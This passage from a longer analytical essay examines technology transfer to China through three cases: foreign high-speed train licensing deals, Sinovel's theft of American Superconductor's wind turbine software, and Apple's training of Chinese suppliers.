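The Alstom and Kawasaki orders followed the same plan. Each company delivered three finished trains and six more as kits, and its partner built the other 51. Chinese workers could study a complete train, then assemble one from foreign parts, then make more and more of the parts themselves. By Alstom's last batch, 65 percent of the content had to be Chinese, according to Fondazione Italia Cina (2011), an Italian-Chinese business association. Alstom (2004) still expected over 620 million euros from its 60 trains, and Kawasaki (2004) expected about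 80 billion yen out of a contract worth 140 billion.

### How Siemens lost and came back

In 2004, Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train plus 390 million euros for the technology, and left as many as 50 items in the tender unanswered. Kawasaki's order came to about 155 million yuan per train, for a slower design than the one Siemens offered. DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (2004) reported that August that the ministry had accepted no German bid.

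When the ministry wanted faster trains in 2005, Siemens tried again, lowering its price and agreeing to transfer its technology comprehensively. ChinaFile, citing unnamed sources, reports that the ministry refused to pay more than 150 million euros for the technology and that Siemens cut its fee to 80 million, about a fifth of its original demand. That November, Siemens won an order for 60 trains.

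The ministry could let Siemens walk away because it had three other suppliers, but Siemens could not replace a customer that was about to build the world's longest high-speed network. As with the carmakers, a bidder that refused the terms would only have left the market to a competitor. The ministry acquired foreign technology centrally and assigned it to the Chinese manufacturers, so they did not bid against one another for it.

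The ministry tried to keep the number of bidders up. Chinese internet users were demanding a boycott of Japanese train makers over wartime atrocities, but the ministry decided that excluding Japan would weaken competition. The Japanese companies Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, so the ministry approached Kawasaki, over the objections of other Japanese firms. Kawasaki's announcement of the order nevertheless lists Hitachi as a member of the consortium. Yoshiyuki Kasai, the chairman of Central Japan Railway, said he had warned Kawasaki that it might create a low-cost competitor, according to a Financial Times article quoted in the forum thread *Japan rolling stock maker China regrets* (2010).

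Brakes were an exception. In 2004, China's economic planning agency let the German company Knorr-Bremse build its own factory in Suzhou without transferring any technology. By about 2012, Knorr had supplied 80 percent of the brake components on Chinese high-speed trains. It may have had too few competitors for a buyer to pressure it by threatening to go elsewhere.

Most of the detail about the bidding comes from Chinese state media, which presented it as a victory. People's Daily claimed that the 2004 defeat made Siemens' share price collapse, but Barrett reports this only as an allegation. Siemens itself, however, confirmed the central condition, technology transfer, by listing it among the contract terms in a November 2005 press release quoted in Railway Technology's *China high speed rail*.

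### What the companies taught and what they held back

A typical contract had four parts, according to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016), which draws on ministry reports and interviews with CSR and CNR engineers. The two sides adapted a foreign model to Chinese conditions, and the foreign company supplied blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training. It did not supply the design principles or the data behind them. A drawing shows how thick a part should be, but an engineer who wants the train to go faster also needs to know what loads the designer assumed. Chinese engineers had to work that out by reverse engineering.

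Kawasaki's contract valued the technology at about 600 million yuan, while the trains cost 9.3 billion. China probably paid more than that for the technology, since the price of the trains may have included part of the payment for it. Ministry officials put total transfer fees at 2.3 billion yuan. Learning to use the technology cost more. Under a plan agreed in 2008, the science ministry spent nearly 10 billion yuan developing faster trains, with the help of 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres.

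Kawasaki had supplied a 200 km/h train. CSR began producing a 350 km/h version in December 2007 and later developed the CRH380A for the Beijing-Shanghai line. A railway ministry spokesman said the CRH380A had 9,600 kilowatts of power, compared with 4,800 in the original foreign models. But experts cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* said China had at best integrated its partners' technology and had not surpassed it.

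Some Chinese engineers agreed that there were gaps. Liu Youmei, who had led the China Star project, told Caixin that "we don't understand the core technology", though he had reason to resent the policy that ended the project. In July 2011 two trains collided at Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Areddy and Shirouzu then reported in *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology* that the network relied on imported signalling parts that local engineers could not fully understand.

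### The effect on Chinese patents

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much the transfer increased Chinese innovation. They used patents that China's patent office granted on applications from 1996 to 2011, and railway yearbooks that recorded which technologies each factory received. The 33 companies of CSR and CNR were in 25 cities.

Patenting was booming all over China, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2004 would have been misleading. The researchers also compared the train-making cities with other cities, and rail-related fields with other fields. Their averages per city show how this works:

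| Patents per city | 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-making cities, rail-related fields | 63 | 384 | 6.1 times |
| Train-making cities, other fields | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.6 times |
| Other cities, rail-related fields | 12 | 53 | 4.5 times |
| Other cities, other fields | 243 | 858 | 3.5 times |

In the train-making cities, growth in rail-related fields was 1.7 times the growth in other fields. Elsewhere the ratio was 1.3, presumably because rail-related fields were doing well across the country. Dividing 1.7 by 1.3 gives an effect of about a third. The full calculation, which uses every year and allows for separate trends by city and by field, gives 42 percent, or about 53 percent if the logarithmic estimate of 0.42 is converted exactly. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times with fields chosen at random and got a significant positive result 3 times.

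About half of the effect came from CSR and CNR. It fell to 21 percent without their patents, and to 20 percent without those of the 1,172 certified railway suppliers. Other companies had therefore gained as well, but almost only in the 63 cities where universities had patented in related fields before the transfer. Being close to a train-making city made no difference, perhaps because the ministry had CSR and CNR work with universities wherever the expertise was. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), also found faster growth in productivity and revenue among nearby firms.

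These results are good evidence that the programme as a whole increased patenting, but weaker evidence about the foreign technology alone, because from 2008 the government was also paying universities and laboratories to work in the same fields. Those research grants could explain part of the increase, including the strong results in cities with good universities. The study also does not show what the same money would have achieved with the China Star. Many of the extra patents were modest. The effect was 38 percent for utility models, which cover changes to a product's shape or structure, and 27 percent for full invention patents.

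### Kawasaki's complaint

CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki in 2008 but continued to build trains derived from the Japanese design and marked the technology for export. China then filed 21 international patent applications covering train assembly, bodies and bogies (the frames that hold the wheels), according to *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, on the website of China's patent office, CNIPA. The applications named the United States, Brazil, Europe, Russia and Japan. In 2011 Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, threatened legal action if the applications violated Kawasaki's agreements with China.

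Kawasaki regarded the trains as copies of its own. Harada Takuma, who had worked on the project for the company, said the licence allowed China to use the technology only at home. "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe," he said (Fitzpatrick, *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*, 2013). The railway ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, replied that the new trains far outperformed Japan's and that the two "cannot be mentioned in the same breath" (China Daily, *China's high-speed rail better than Shinkansen*, 2011). CSR said it had developed the faster version's technology independently.

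Both sides could be partly right. If Harada described the licence correctly, CSR would breach it by exporting a train that still contained licensed technology, even if its engineers had improved the rest. The ministry's comparison of performance does not resolve that complaint. An engineer at a Siemens subsidiary told Caixin that his company's contract for the CRH380 also barred exports, which makes Harada's account more believable. But companies usually keep such contracts secret, and no court compared the licence with the trains because Kawasaki had dropped its plan to sue by 2013.

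The original transfer was a paid licence, not a theft, and the remaining dispute is over whether CSR went beyond it. Patents would not have settled that, because a patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and not obvious, but not whether the applicant has kept a contract. A patent on an improvement also gives no right to use the older invention it builds on. CSR could own a valid patent on a better bogie and still need Kawasaki's permission to sell it in a country where Kawasaki held a patent on the basic design.

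### Later sales in China and competition abroad

Bombardier, which owned half of its joint venture, did best in China over the long run. The venture won an order for 80 very fast trains worth 27.4 billion yuan, and Bombardier expected to receive about half of that. The venture later built the CR400AF, a train designed to China's own standard, and won contracts to maintain trains it had made.

Siemens increasingly sold parts. DW's *Full Speed Ahead* (2009) reports that Siemens's share of a 2009 order for 100 trains was 750 million euros, less than a fifth of the total, although the company said it had won five of the last six Chinese contracts for trains faster than 300 km/h. Kawasaki fared worse. The Auto Channel's *China to buy bullet trains made with Kawasaki tech* (2009) reports that the ministry ordered 140 trains that year for 45 billion yuan from Sifang, Kawasaki's former partner, which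 would build them with Kawasaki technology. It is unclear how much Kawasaki earned from them in licence fees.

In 2011, Alstom's chief executive, Patrick Kron, accused Siemens of letting know-how leak to Chinese companies and said Alstom had been more careful. Yet Alstom's 2004 contract had transferred seven key technologies. Alstom may have protected itself mainly by selling a 200 km/h regional train rather than its fastest one.

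Chinese companies took longer to win high-speed orders abroad than their competitors had feared. By about 2012 they had not exported any competitive high-speed trains. In 2014 CNR beat Kawasaki and others to supply new subway cars for Boston. *Japanese manufacturers face stiff competition from China in U.S. rail car market* (The Japan Times, 2015) quotes an official at a Japanese manufacturer complaining of "dumping-like price offers". Subway cars do not need high-speed technology, so the transfers of 2004 explain little of Kawasaki's loss. CSR and CNR merged in 2015 to form CRRC. In 2023 a line between Jakarta and Bandung in Indonesia opened with Chinese trains running at 350 km/h.

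The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* reports that Chinese high-speed trains cost a third to a half as much as foreign ones. It credits the steady flow of domestic projects, which let suppliers invest and cut their costs. *Heading Off Track* (2021), by ITIF, an American think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy, blames unfair practices for CRRC's rise. It notes that buyers in large rail projects commonly demand local content but not technology transfer. Both explanations can be true, since China needed foreign designs and a huge home market to make such trains cheaply.

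Kawasaki probably could not have prevented this by refusing to sell. The ministry could have ordered more trains from Bombardier, Alstom or Siemens, and Kawasaki would have lost the contract and still faced a Chinese competitor that they had trained. If all four had refused, the ministry would have had to go back to trains like the China Star. Zhang Shuguang, a ministry spokesman, said China might then have needed more than a decade to catch up, though he was defending the decision to buy.

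## Wind turbines: the theft of American Superconductor's control software

The foreign train makers handed over their drawings because their contracts required it. American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company that made electrical controls for wind turbines, sold working parts to the Beijing turbine maker Sinovel but kept their software's source code secret. In 2011 Sinovel obtained part of that code through one of AMSC's engineers. Courts in Austria, the United States and China all dealt with the case, so it is probably the best-documented theft of technology by a Chinese customer.

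### A supplier with one main customer

Sinovel began by licensing a 1.5-megawatt turbine from the German company Fuhrländer in 2005, and it went on to build thousands of them, according to Greentech Media's *American Superconductor Files Suit Against China Wind Giant Sinovel*. AMSC supplied the control system and the power converters, which adapt a turbine's uneven output to the grid. AMSC's chief executive, Gregory Yurek, told shareholders that by the end of 2009 Sinovel ranked third among turbine makers, behind Vestas of Denmark and the American company GE.

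As its customer Sinovel grew, AMSC's revenue rose from $52 million in the year to March 2007 to $316 million in the year to March 2010, when it made its first annual profit since its founding in 1987. Sinovel provided 67 to 70 percent of revenue in each of the three years to March 2011, according to AMSC's *Form 10-K* (2011), its annual report to the US securities regulator. In May 2010 Sinovel signed another contract with AMSC, worth about $445 million, for deliveries starting in April 2011.

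### How AMSC protected its software, and how the protection failed

Programmers write source code, which people can read and change, but machines run a compiled version that is very hard to read. AMSC encrypted the software in its parts, so Sinovel could run a turbine but could not rewrite its control software or adapt it to another company's converters.

AMSC also kept its most sensitive work outside China. Its turbine designers worked in Klagenfurt, Austria, and it developed the converter software in Wisconsin. A factory in Suzhou built and tested converters. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and AMSC restricted access to secret information. It told investors that it was "careful to limit the technology we provide" in China.

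These measures made it hard for Sinovel to get the code from the product or the factory in Suzhou, but they gave much less protection against a senior engineer in Austria who worked with the code every day. The engineer, Dejan Karabasevic, headed the automation engineering department in Klagenfurt and was unhappy about a change in his responsibilities. On 26 February 2011 a Sinovel manager emailed him a job contract worth 11 million yuan, about $1.7 million, to run until 2017, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. He resigned in March.

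AMSC concluded that Karabasevic had given Sinovel parts of the source code that controlled the 1.5-megawatt turbine, along with altered converter software that bypassed the encryption. It did not believe that Sinovel had received the converter's source code, or the code for the 3, 5 and 6-megawatt turbines the two companies had developed together. US prosecutors later said that Karabasevic had copied the converter's source code to a computer in Austria. Both accounts can be right if he sent Sinovel only a compiled version.

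Sharing little had therefore limited what Sinovel could take from AMSC, but the 1.5-megawatt model was the one Sinovel had built by the thousand.

### The refused deliveries

On 31 March 2011 Sinovel refused to accept parts worth about $65 million and declined to pay the $62 million it owed for earlier deliveries. "People were shocked," a product manager recalled in WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). His company had still been hiring. On 5 April, AMSC (2011) told investors it thought Sinovel wanted to use up its stock of parts before accepting more.

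The two companies had spent March negotiating over "low voltage ride-through", a function that keeps a turbine running when the grid voltage briefly drops. Sinovel wanted a custom version and asked for the extra hardware for free. AMSC agreed on 31 March, on condition that Sinovel accepted the deliveries. Sinovel refused, saying it already had too many parts. By then Sinovel had much less need to bargain, because Karabasevic had copied the converter code on 7 March.

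In June, AMSC's staff found that Sinovel's turbines in China contained a version of the software that AMSC had never sold to Sinovel. Austrian police arrested Karabasevic in July.

According to Power Magazine, Sinovel said it had stopped paying because AMSC's products broke the contract and did not meet the requirements of State Grid, China's main grid operator. Sinovel denied buying any secrets and said it did not need them because it had more than 800 engineers and was "technically far ahead of the industry" (quoted in Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*). Faulty parts would be a good reason not to pay a supplier, but they would not explain how software Sinovel had not bought got into the turbines.

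### Proceedings in Austria, the United States and China

Austria acted fastest, and the court in Klagenfurt convicted Karabasevic on 23 September 2011 after he confessed. He received 12 months in jail and two years of probation, and had to pay 200,000 euros in damages, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*. Power Magazine gives the sentence as three years in prison, probably because it counted the probation.

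The American case took almost seven years from the theft to the verdict. Sinovel had installed software compiled from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts, and the companies that built and ran the turbines helped investigators. In June 2013 a grand jury charged Sinovel, two of its employees and Karabasevic (Department of Justice, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft*). Sinovel then disputed whether prosecutors had properly served the summons, but an appeals court ruled against the company in July 2015 (National Law Review, *Motion to Quash Service Is Not a Collateral Order*, 2015). Prosecutors told the court that Sinovel "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid the case (BloombergQuint, *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*).

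On 24 January 2018, after an 11-day trial, a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. The judge found in July that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million. He fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum the law allowed, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. The two Sinovel employees were in China and Karabasevic was in Serbia, so the company stood trial alone.

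In China, AMSC had started four proceedings in September 2011. More than five years later it had not won any of them, as AMSC told investors in its annual report for the year to March 2017:

| Proceeding | What AMSC wanted | Position in spring 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration in Beijing | About $70 million for past deliveries, and fulfilment of orders worth about $667 million | Still in an early technical review; Sinovel had made claims of its own for about $189 million |
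| Trade secrets case in Beijing | About $421 million | No decision; AMSC had moved the case to a new specialised court in 2015 |
| Copyright case in Beijing | About $6 million | The court dismissed it for lack of evidence in 2015; AMSC awaited a ruling on its appeal |
| Copyright case in Hainan | About $0.2 million | Two courts dismissed it for lack of evidence; AMSC planned a further appeal |

The dismissals look odd given the confession in Austria. Chinese civil procedure gives a plaintiff little power to obtain documents from the other side, so copying is hard to prove even before an impartial judge. Favouritism towards a large Chinese company could also explain the dismissals, and the rulings alone do not show which explanation is correct.

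The companies settled on 3 July 2018, three days before the American court sentenced Sinovel. Sinovel agreed to pay $57.5 million, and both sides agreed to withdraw their Chinese cases. AMSC also granted Sinovel a licence to use some of its technology in one type of turbine (AMSC, 2018). AMSC announced that the last instalment arrived that December. The total was about a tenth of the loss the judge had found, and it covered most but not all of what AMSC had demanded in arbitration for past deliveries alone.

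### How much of AMSC's loss came from the theft

Prosecutors presented evidence at the trial that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, after the theft. The company's accounts suggest that the theft caused much of this loss, but not all.

Nearly all the revenue AMSC lost had come from Sinovel. AMSC's revenue from other customers was about $94 million in the year to March 2010 and $92 million in the following year. In the five years to March 2017, its total annual revenue ranged from $71 million to $96 million. AMSC therefore kept roughly the same amount of business from other customers, and it does not seem to have lost many of them because of the stolen code.

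How much to blame on the theft therefore depends on whether Sinovel would have kept buying without it, and there are reasons to doubt that it would have. Some of Sinovel's unpaid bills were more than six months old by the end of March 2011, so the payment problems began well before the job offer to Karabasevic. AMSC later cut its reported revenue for the last quarter of 2010 from $114 million to $32 million, mostly because it could not be reasonably sure that Sinovel and some other Chinese customers would pay. China also installed fewer turbines in 2012 than in 2011, and Sinovel would probably have delayed or cancelled some orders even without the theft.

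On the other hand, a customer with thousands of turbines in the field can't easily break with the only company able to update their software. The stolen code removed that obstacle. Most likely, Sinovel was short of money and overstocked, and the theft let it turn a payment dispute into a complete break.

AMSC's share price fell before the theft became public. It dropped by nearly 50 percent on 6 April 2011, the day after the company announced the refused deliveries (Fox Business' *American Superconductor Cuts Outlook, Shares Plunge*). It went from about $25 at the start of April to a low of $7.40 by the end of June. Investors were reacting to the loss of the main customer and to doubts about the accounts. Some sued AMSC for fraud, but in July 2012 a judge dismissed their claims under the main securities law because they had not shown strong enough signs of intent, InsureReinsure reported.

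The job losses took years. AMSC had 848 employees in March 2011 and 599 that August, so the figure of almost 700 must include later cuts. Some of those cuts may have had causes other than the break with Sinovel, since AMSC had lost money in every year but one before it.

Prosecutors put the damage at more than $800 million by adding the bills Sinovel owed to the full price of its future orders, without subtracting what AMSC would have spent to fill them. In the quarter to September 2010, AMSC kept about 39 percent of its revenue after production costs. At that rate, the $667 million of undelivered orders would have earned it about $263 million. Adding the $70 million owed for past deliveries and about $100 million that AMSC wrote off for surplus stock and purchase commitments gives roughly $430 million. This probably overstates the loss from the theft alone, because it assumes that Sinovel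 would otherwise have honoured every order.

AMSC valued the software at 7.5 million euros, the cost of five years' work by 15 programmers. It was worth far more to the company because it protected hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware sales.

### Dependence as a motive

The encryption that protected AMSC's sales also gave Sinovel a reason to steal the source code. Without it, Sinovel had to ask AMSC whenever it wanted to add a function such as ride-through to its turbines. Sinovel could not easily switch suppliers either, although it had founded its own converter maker, Guotong. AMSC's president told Greentech Media that Sinovel might want to alter the code so that its turbines would work with Guotong's converters. In Hainan, AMSC alleged that Guotong converters had already replaced its own in some turbines that still ran AMSC's control software. Prosecutors said Sinovel simply wanted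 to upgrade turbines and build new ones without paying AMSC.

A supplier's dependence on one Chinese customer did not always lead to theft. The Finnish company The Switch sold generators and converters to Goldwind, Sinovel's main Chinese competitor, which provided 87 percent of its 2010 revenue. The Switch was even more dependent on a single Chinese customer than AMSC was, but no comparable theft came to light. AMSC knew these figures because it had agreed to buy The Switch in March 2011, just before it lost Sinovel as a customer.

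### Sinovel's decline and the companies that licensed designs

Sinovel lost its lead in China to Goldwind in 2011, despite the theft. China's securities regulator later found that Sinovel had inflated its 2011 profit, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted the company in 2020. The stolen code could help Sinovel maintain and upgrade an existing model, but buyers were moving to larger turbines, for which it had relied on joint development with AMSC. It had also cut itself off from the American market. Weak demand and poor finances probably did more damage than losing AMSC's help or the American market.

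Goldwind instead made small turbines under licence from German firms, then developed larger ones with the German design company Vensys, and bought a majority of Vensys in 2008. Mingyang, another Chinese manufacturer, developed turbines with the German engineering firm Aerodyn. Goldwind and Mingyang are still among the world's largest turbine makers. Joint development can teach a manufacturer why a part has its shape, which the train makers' drawings did not explain. Owning Vensys also allowed Goldwind to change its designs without asking anyone.

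European design firms had good reason to license their designs to Chinese companies. Many earned their money from licences and engineering fees and built few turbines themselves, so a successful Chinese licensee threatened them less than it would have threatened Vestas. AMSC ran the same kind of business through its Austrian subsidiary. It licensed whole turbine designs, trained customers' workers and helped customers find local suppliers. Its clients included a research institute of the train maker CSR.

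Licensing alone does not explain why Goldwind lasted and Sinovel didn't, since Sinovel also started with a German licence and developed its larger models with a foreign partner. Unlike Sinovel, Goldwind had bought the company that designed its turbines, but it was also in better financial shape when the Chinese market slowed.

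## Apple's suppliers: training through contract manufacturing

While AMSC hid its source code from the Chinese company that bought its parts, Apple was buying from Chinese factories and had to teach them a great deal before they could make what it wanted. It did this without a joint venture, and no ownership rule required it to. In *Apple in China*, the journalist Patrick McGee argues that this training helped turn China into a technological power. He has strong evidence of how Apple taught its suppliers, but his best-known figures mostly measure things other than training.

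### Engineers, machines and glass

Apple made its own computers for about twenty years. In 1996 it was close to bankruptcy and began hiring contract manufacturers, at first in South Korea, Taiwan and several other countries. It made none of its products in China in 1999 and almost all of them there by 2009, according to McGee's slides in LSTA's *Apple in China* (2025). Its main assembler was the Taiwanese company Foxconn, which had large factories in Shenzhen and other Chinese cities.

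Companies normally design products that factories already know how to make. Apple's designers largely ignored that limit, as McGee explains in the Hoover Institution's *How iPhones Built A Superpower With Patrick McGee*, and its engineers then worked out with a supplier how to build the product. The engineers stayed at the factories for weeks, installing machines and solving problems alongside local staff. Apple specialists also looked for advanced techniques in Germany, Austria and Japan, including some from luxury watchmaking, and taught them to suppliers in China, so some of the technology that Chinese factories learned from Apple was not American.

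McGee (2025), in *How Apple helped China become America's biggest tech rival*, reports that by 2014 so many engineers were travelling that Apple persuaded United Airlines to fly from San Francisco to Chengdu three times a week. Apple promised to buy enough first-class seats to make the route profitable.

When a factory lacked the right equipment, Apple bought and installed it. By 2012 Apple had $7.3 billion of machinery in China, more than the value of its American buildings and shops combined. Apple could move a machine to another supplier, but the people who had learned to run it kept their skills.

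The screen of the first iPhone shows how this worked. In January 2007, with the phone due on sale in June, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, demanded glass because his keys had scratched a plastic prototype. The American company Corning made the glass, and Lens Technology, a Chinese company, cut, shaped and hardened it. TPK, a Taiwanese start-up with a factory in Xiamen, added the coating that registers a finger's touch. Apple and its suppliers developed a way to etch both sides of the glass, instead of only one as usual, and a way to bond the display, touch sensor and cover with heat and pressure. This account comes from China Books Review's *How the iPhone was Made in China* (2025), a chapter of McGee's book.

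Both suppliers had relevant experience before they worked with Apple. Lens was making small glass screens for Motorola with about 1,000 workers, and TPK's founder had worked on touch panels since 1997. Apple gave them a harder problem, expert help and much larger orders.

Apple also wanted more than one company that could do the same work, because competition kept prices down. Its procurement specialist, Tony Blevins, would put suppliers in neighbouring hotel rooms and go from one to the next, hinting that a competitor had just offered less. Each extra supplier strengthened Apple's bargaining position but also meant that one more company had learned how to make the part.

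### What the suppliers paid for the lessons

Foxconn won customers by paying for their moulds and other tooling, which could cost up to a million dollars per product. It expected to earn the money back by choosing the components, but Apple took control of them. Foxconn's net profit margin fell from 10.6 percent in 2000 to 2.4 percent in 2011. Its revenue doubled between 2007 and 2011, but its profit rose only from $2.41 billion to $2.53 billion. For the first iPhone, Foxconn agreed to bear the cost of any failure within a year of purchase, and about one phone in seven came back.

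Suppliers accepted such terms partly for the volume of orders and partly for the training. Doug Guthrie, a China scholar hired by Apple as an adviser, heard from dozens of them that Apple was extremely hard to work with. When he suggested that they stop, they answered, "We can't. We learn so much." Siemens and Kawasaki had charged China a fee for their train technology. Apple charged none, but it benefited similarly by paying its suppliers less than they would otherwise have accepted.

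### The 28 million people trained

McGee writes that Apple has trained at least 28 million workers since 2008, more than California's labour force, and that most of them were in China. The number comes from Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2024), where it refers to "supplier employees trained on their workplace rights". Suppliers generally give this training at orientation, and it covers labour law, health and safety, and Apple's code of conduct, so a worker could complete it without learning how to make a phone. The 28 million is also a worldwide total, and in 2023 the training took place in 12 countries and regions.

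Apple separately counted more than 7 million supplier employees who had taken technical training, professional development or "enrichment courses", and 25,000 participants in its programme for automation technicians. These figures come closer to measuring technology transfer, but they still leave out what Apple's engineers taught on the production line. That teaching probably mattered most, and nobody has published a figure for it.

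The claim has grown as others have repeated it. The presenter of WBUR's *Did Apple empower China?* (2025) said that Apple had trained 28 million Chinese workers "in high tech and manufacturing". Apple (2025) raised its count of people trained in workplace rights to over 30 million, and McGee's later slides use 30 million as the number of workers trained. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026) puts the workplace-rights count at over 33 million.

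### The 55 billion dollars a year

Apple's own staff calculated this figure by adding up what the company contributed to China as of 2015. They had a reason to find a large number. In March 2013, just after Xi Jinping became president, state television accused Apple of giving Chinese customers inferior warranties, and the company came to fear that China would ban its products. Officials thought Apple gave too little back to the country, where it had no joint ventures compared with Samsung's three dozen or so.

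According to McGee, the $55 billion consisted mainly of the salaries and training costs of three million workers in the supply chain, plus equipment for hundreds of production lines. Most of these people worked for Foxconn and other suppliers, so Apple paid their wages through the price of its products. That is a purchase. Investment in the strict sense is spending on things that stay useful for years, such as machines and buildings, and Apple's *2015 Form 10-K* (2015), its annual report, shows how much of that there was:

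| Apple in 2015 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| McGee's figure for yearly investment in China | 55 |
| Capital spending worldwide | 11.2 |
| Research and development worldwide | 8.1 |
| Cost of sales worldwide | 140.1 |

Even if Apple had made all its capital spending in China, that would have been only a fifth of the $55 billion. Training is also an investment in a looser sense, but McGee doesn't separate spending on it from wages. Open Forum's *How Apple built China* omits wages and describes the money as "mainly for machinery and training".

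McGee adds in his slides that Apple's total spending in China was two to three times the $55 billion, or $110 billion to $165 billion. The upper end is hard to believe because it exceeds Apple's worldwide cost of sales.

### The 275 billion dollar pledge

In April 2016 Chinese regulators shut down Apple's online book and film stores. The following month its chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Beijing and signed a memorandum with the economic planning agency. The Information's *Inside Tim Cook’s Secret $275 Billion Deal with Chinese Authorities* later revealed the memorandum, using internal documents. According to a summary in The China Project's *What did Apple get out of its secret, $275 billion China deal*, Apple promised to help Chinese manufacturers develop "the most advanced manufacturing technologies", buy more Chinese components and work with Chinese universities. In return it seems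 to have won exemptions from several rules, and it did not have to share its operating system's source code.

The $275 billion was an estimate, in separate Apple documents, of "spending over five years". It equals five times $55 billion, and McGee links the two figures in TaiwanPlus' *How Apple Developed China’s Tech Landscape With Patrick McGee*. They are therefore probably one estimate, and adding them would count the same money twice. Apple did promise to invest "many billions of dollars more" than before, but it would have spent most of the $275 billion on making iPhones anyway.

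This agreement came closer to what the US government calls forced technology transfer than anything Apple had done before, because regulators had just shown they could close parts of its business. But by then Apple had been training suppliers for well over a decade for its own reasons.

### The Marshall Plan comparison

McGee says Apple's investments in China exceeded the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The plan cost $13.3 billion over four years, or about $135 billion in today's money. That is roughly $34 billion a year, which is less than Apple's $55 billion.

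The comparison fails in other respects. Marshall aid was about 3 percent of the recipient countries' national income, while $55 billion was about half a percent of China's economy in 2015. Most of the aid was also a gift, whereas Apple received hundreds of millions of devices for its money and sold them at a large profit. A fairer comparison would use only what Apple spent on equipment and teaching, which was certainly much less than $55 billion.

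McGee's argument about where the money went is stronger. The Marshall Plan covered food, ports, power stations and farming in 16 countries, with limited technical assistance, while Apple concentrated on one industry in one country and sent its best engineers. A modest sum spent that way could teach an industry more than a large sum spent on wages, but any such effect would have to show up in what the suppliers could do afterwards.

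### Luxshare's path to the iPhone

Luxshare's founder, Wang Laichun, worked at Foxconn for about ten years before she took charge of Luxshare in 2004. The company made cables and connectors, and Foxconn was its main early customer. It later supplied Apple directly and began assembling AirPods in 2017. In 2020 it agreed to buy an iPhone factory near Shanghai from Wistron, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and a year later it was assembling iPhones.

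Luxshare did all this without theft or a government rule. Wang brought experience from Foxconn, Foxconn's orders gave the young company practice and income, and the Wistron purchase came with a working production line and its staff. State support may also have helped. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in 2024 Luxshare's general manager credited the "great support of Party committees and governments at every level", though Chinese executives have good reason to thank officials in public.

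The Taiwanese assemblers lost business to Luxshare, and Apple gained an alternative to Foxconn. Know-how that Apple had helped Taiwanese companies develop thus reached Luxshare, a Chinese company, and Apple gave it a growing share of orders.

### From Apple's suppliers to Huawei and Xiaomi

Apple shipped about 5 million iPhones in 2007 and 230 million in 2015. If it redesigned the phone and dropped a part, the company that made the part could go bankrupt. McGee says Apple therefore told suppliers to earn no more than half their revenue from it and to grow just as fast with other customers. Apple did not enforce the limit strictly, since Luxshare has earned well over half its revenue from Apple in recent years. But Apple encouraged suppliers to sell their new skills to other phone makers, many of them Chinese.

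Lens, for instance, went on to supply glass to Huawei and Xiaomi. Chinese brands, led by Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, had 10 percent of their home market in 2009, 35 percent in 2011 and 74 percent in 2014, according to Counterpoint Research figures that McGee cites. They now sell more than half the world's smartphones.

These companies clearly used some of Apple's suppliers, but it is much less certain how much Apple's training contributed to their success. Google's free Android software spread in the same years, and chip companies sold processors with nearly complete phone designs, so a new brand could enter the market without much engineering of its own. Chinese firms had also learned from other foreign companies earlier. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Huawei, ZTE and TCL were already doing "substantial business" with foreign contract manufacturers in the early 2000s, well before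 the iPhone existed.

McGee interviewed more than 200 people who had worked for Apple. They are well placed to describe what Apple taught, but they saw less of how Xiaomi used it. Bai and colleagues compared the specific strengths of thousands of pairs of cars to test whether Chinese carmakers had learned from their partners. Nobody has run a similar test for phones, such as checking whether brands that shared more suppliers with Apple improved faster.

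McGee sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. In his essay he writes that "the iPhone didn't kill Nokia; Chinese imitators of the iPhone did". In his book, HTC of Taiwan and Samsung hurt Nokia first with Android phones, and Chinese brands followed. This is more plausible, because Nokia was already in steep decline by 2011, when Chinese brands had only about a third of their home market. He also told WBUR that Apple's training was "a dominant reason" for China's success in electric cars. But BYD bought a carmaker four years before the first iPhone, and Tesla's suppliers are a more direct source of automotive know-how.

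### Did Apple arm a rival?

McGee argues that Apple's transfer of know-how was important enough to count as a geopolitical event, and that Apple made itself dependent on an authoritarian government in the process. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* praises his research but rejects this conclusion. It argues that Apple and its suppliers both gained, that consumers got better and cheaper phones, and that the new Chinese brands were ordinary competition. It also says that Beijing's demands on Apple are much like those it makes on every other company, foreign or Chinese.

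Apple's accounts support the claim that training suppliers benefited both sides. Its annual profit rose from $69 million in 2003 to $41.7 billion in 2012, and according to McGee's slides, it earned about 80 percent of the smartphone industry's profits on 20 percent of sales.

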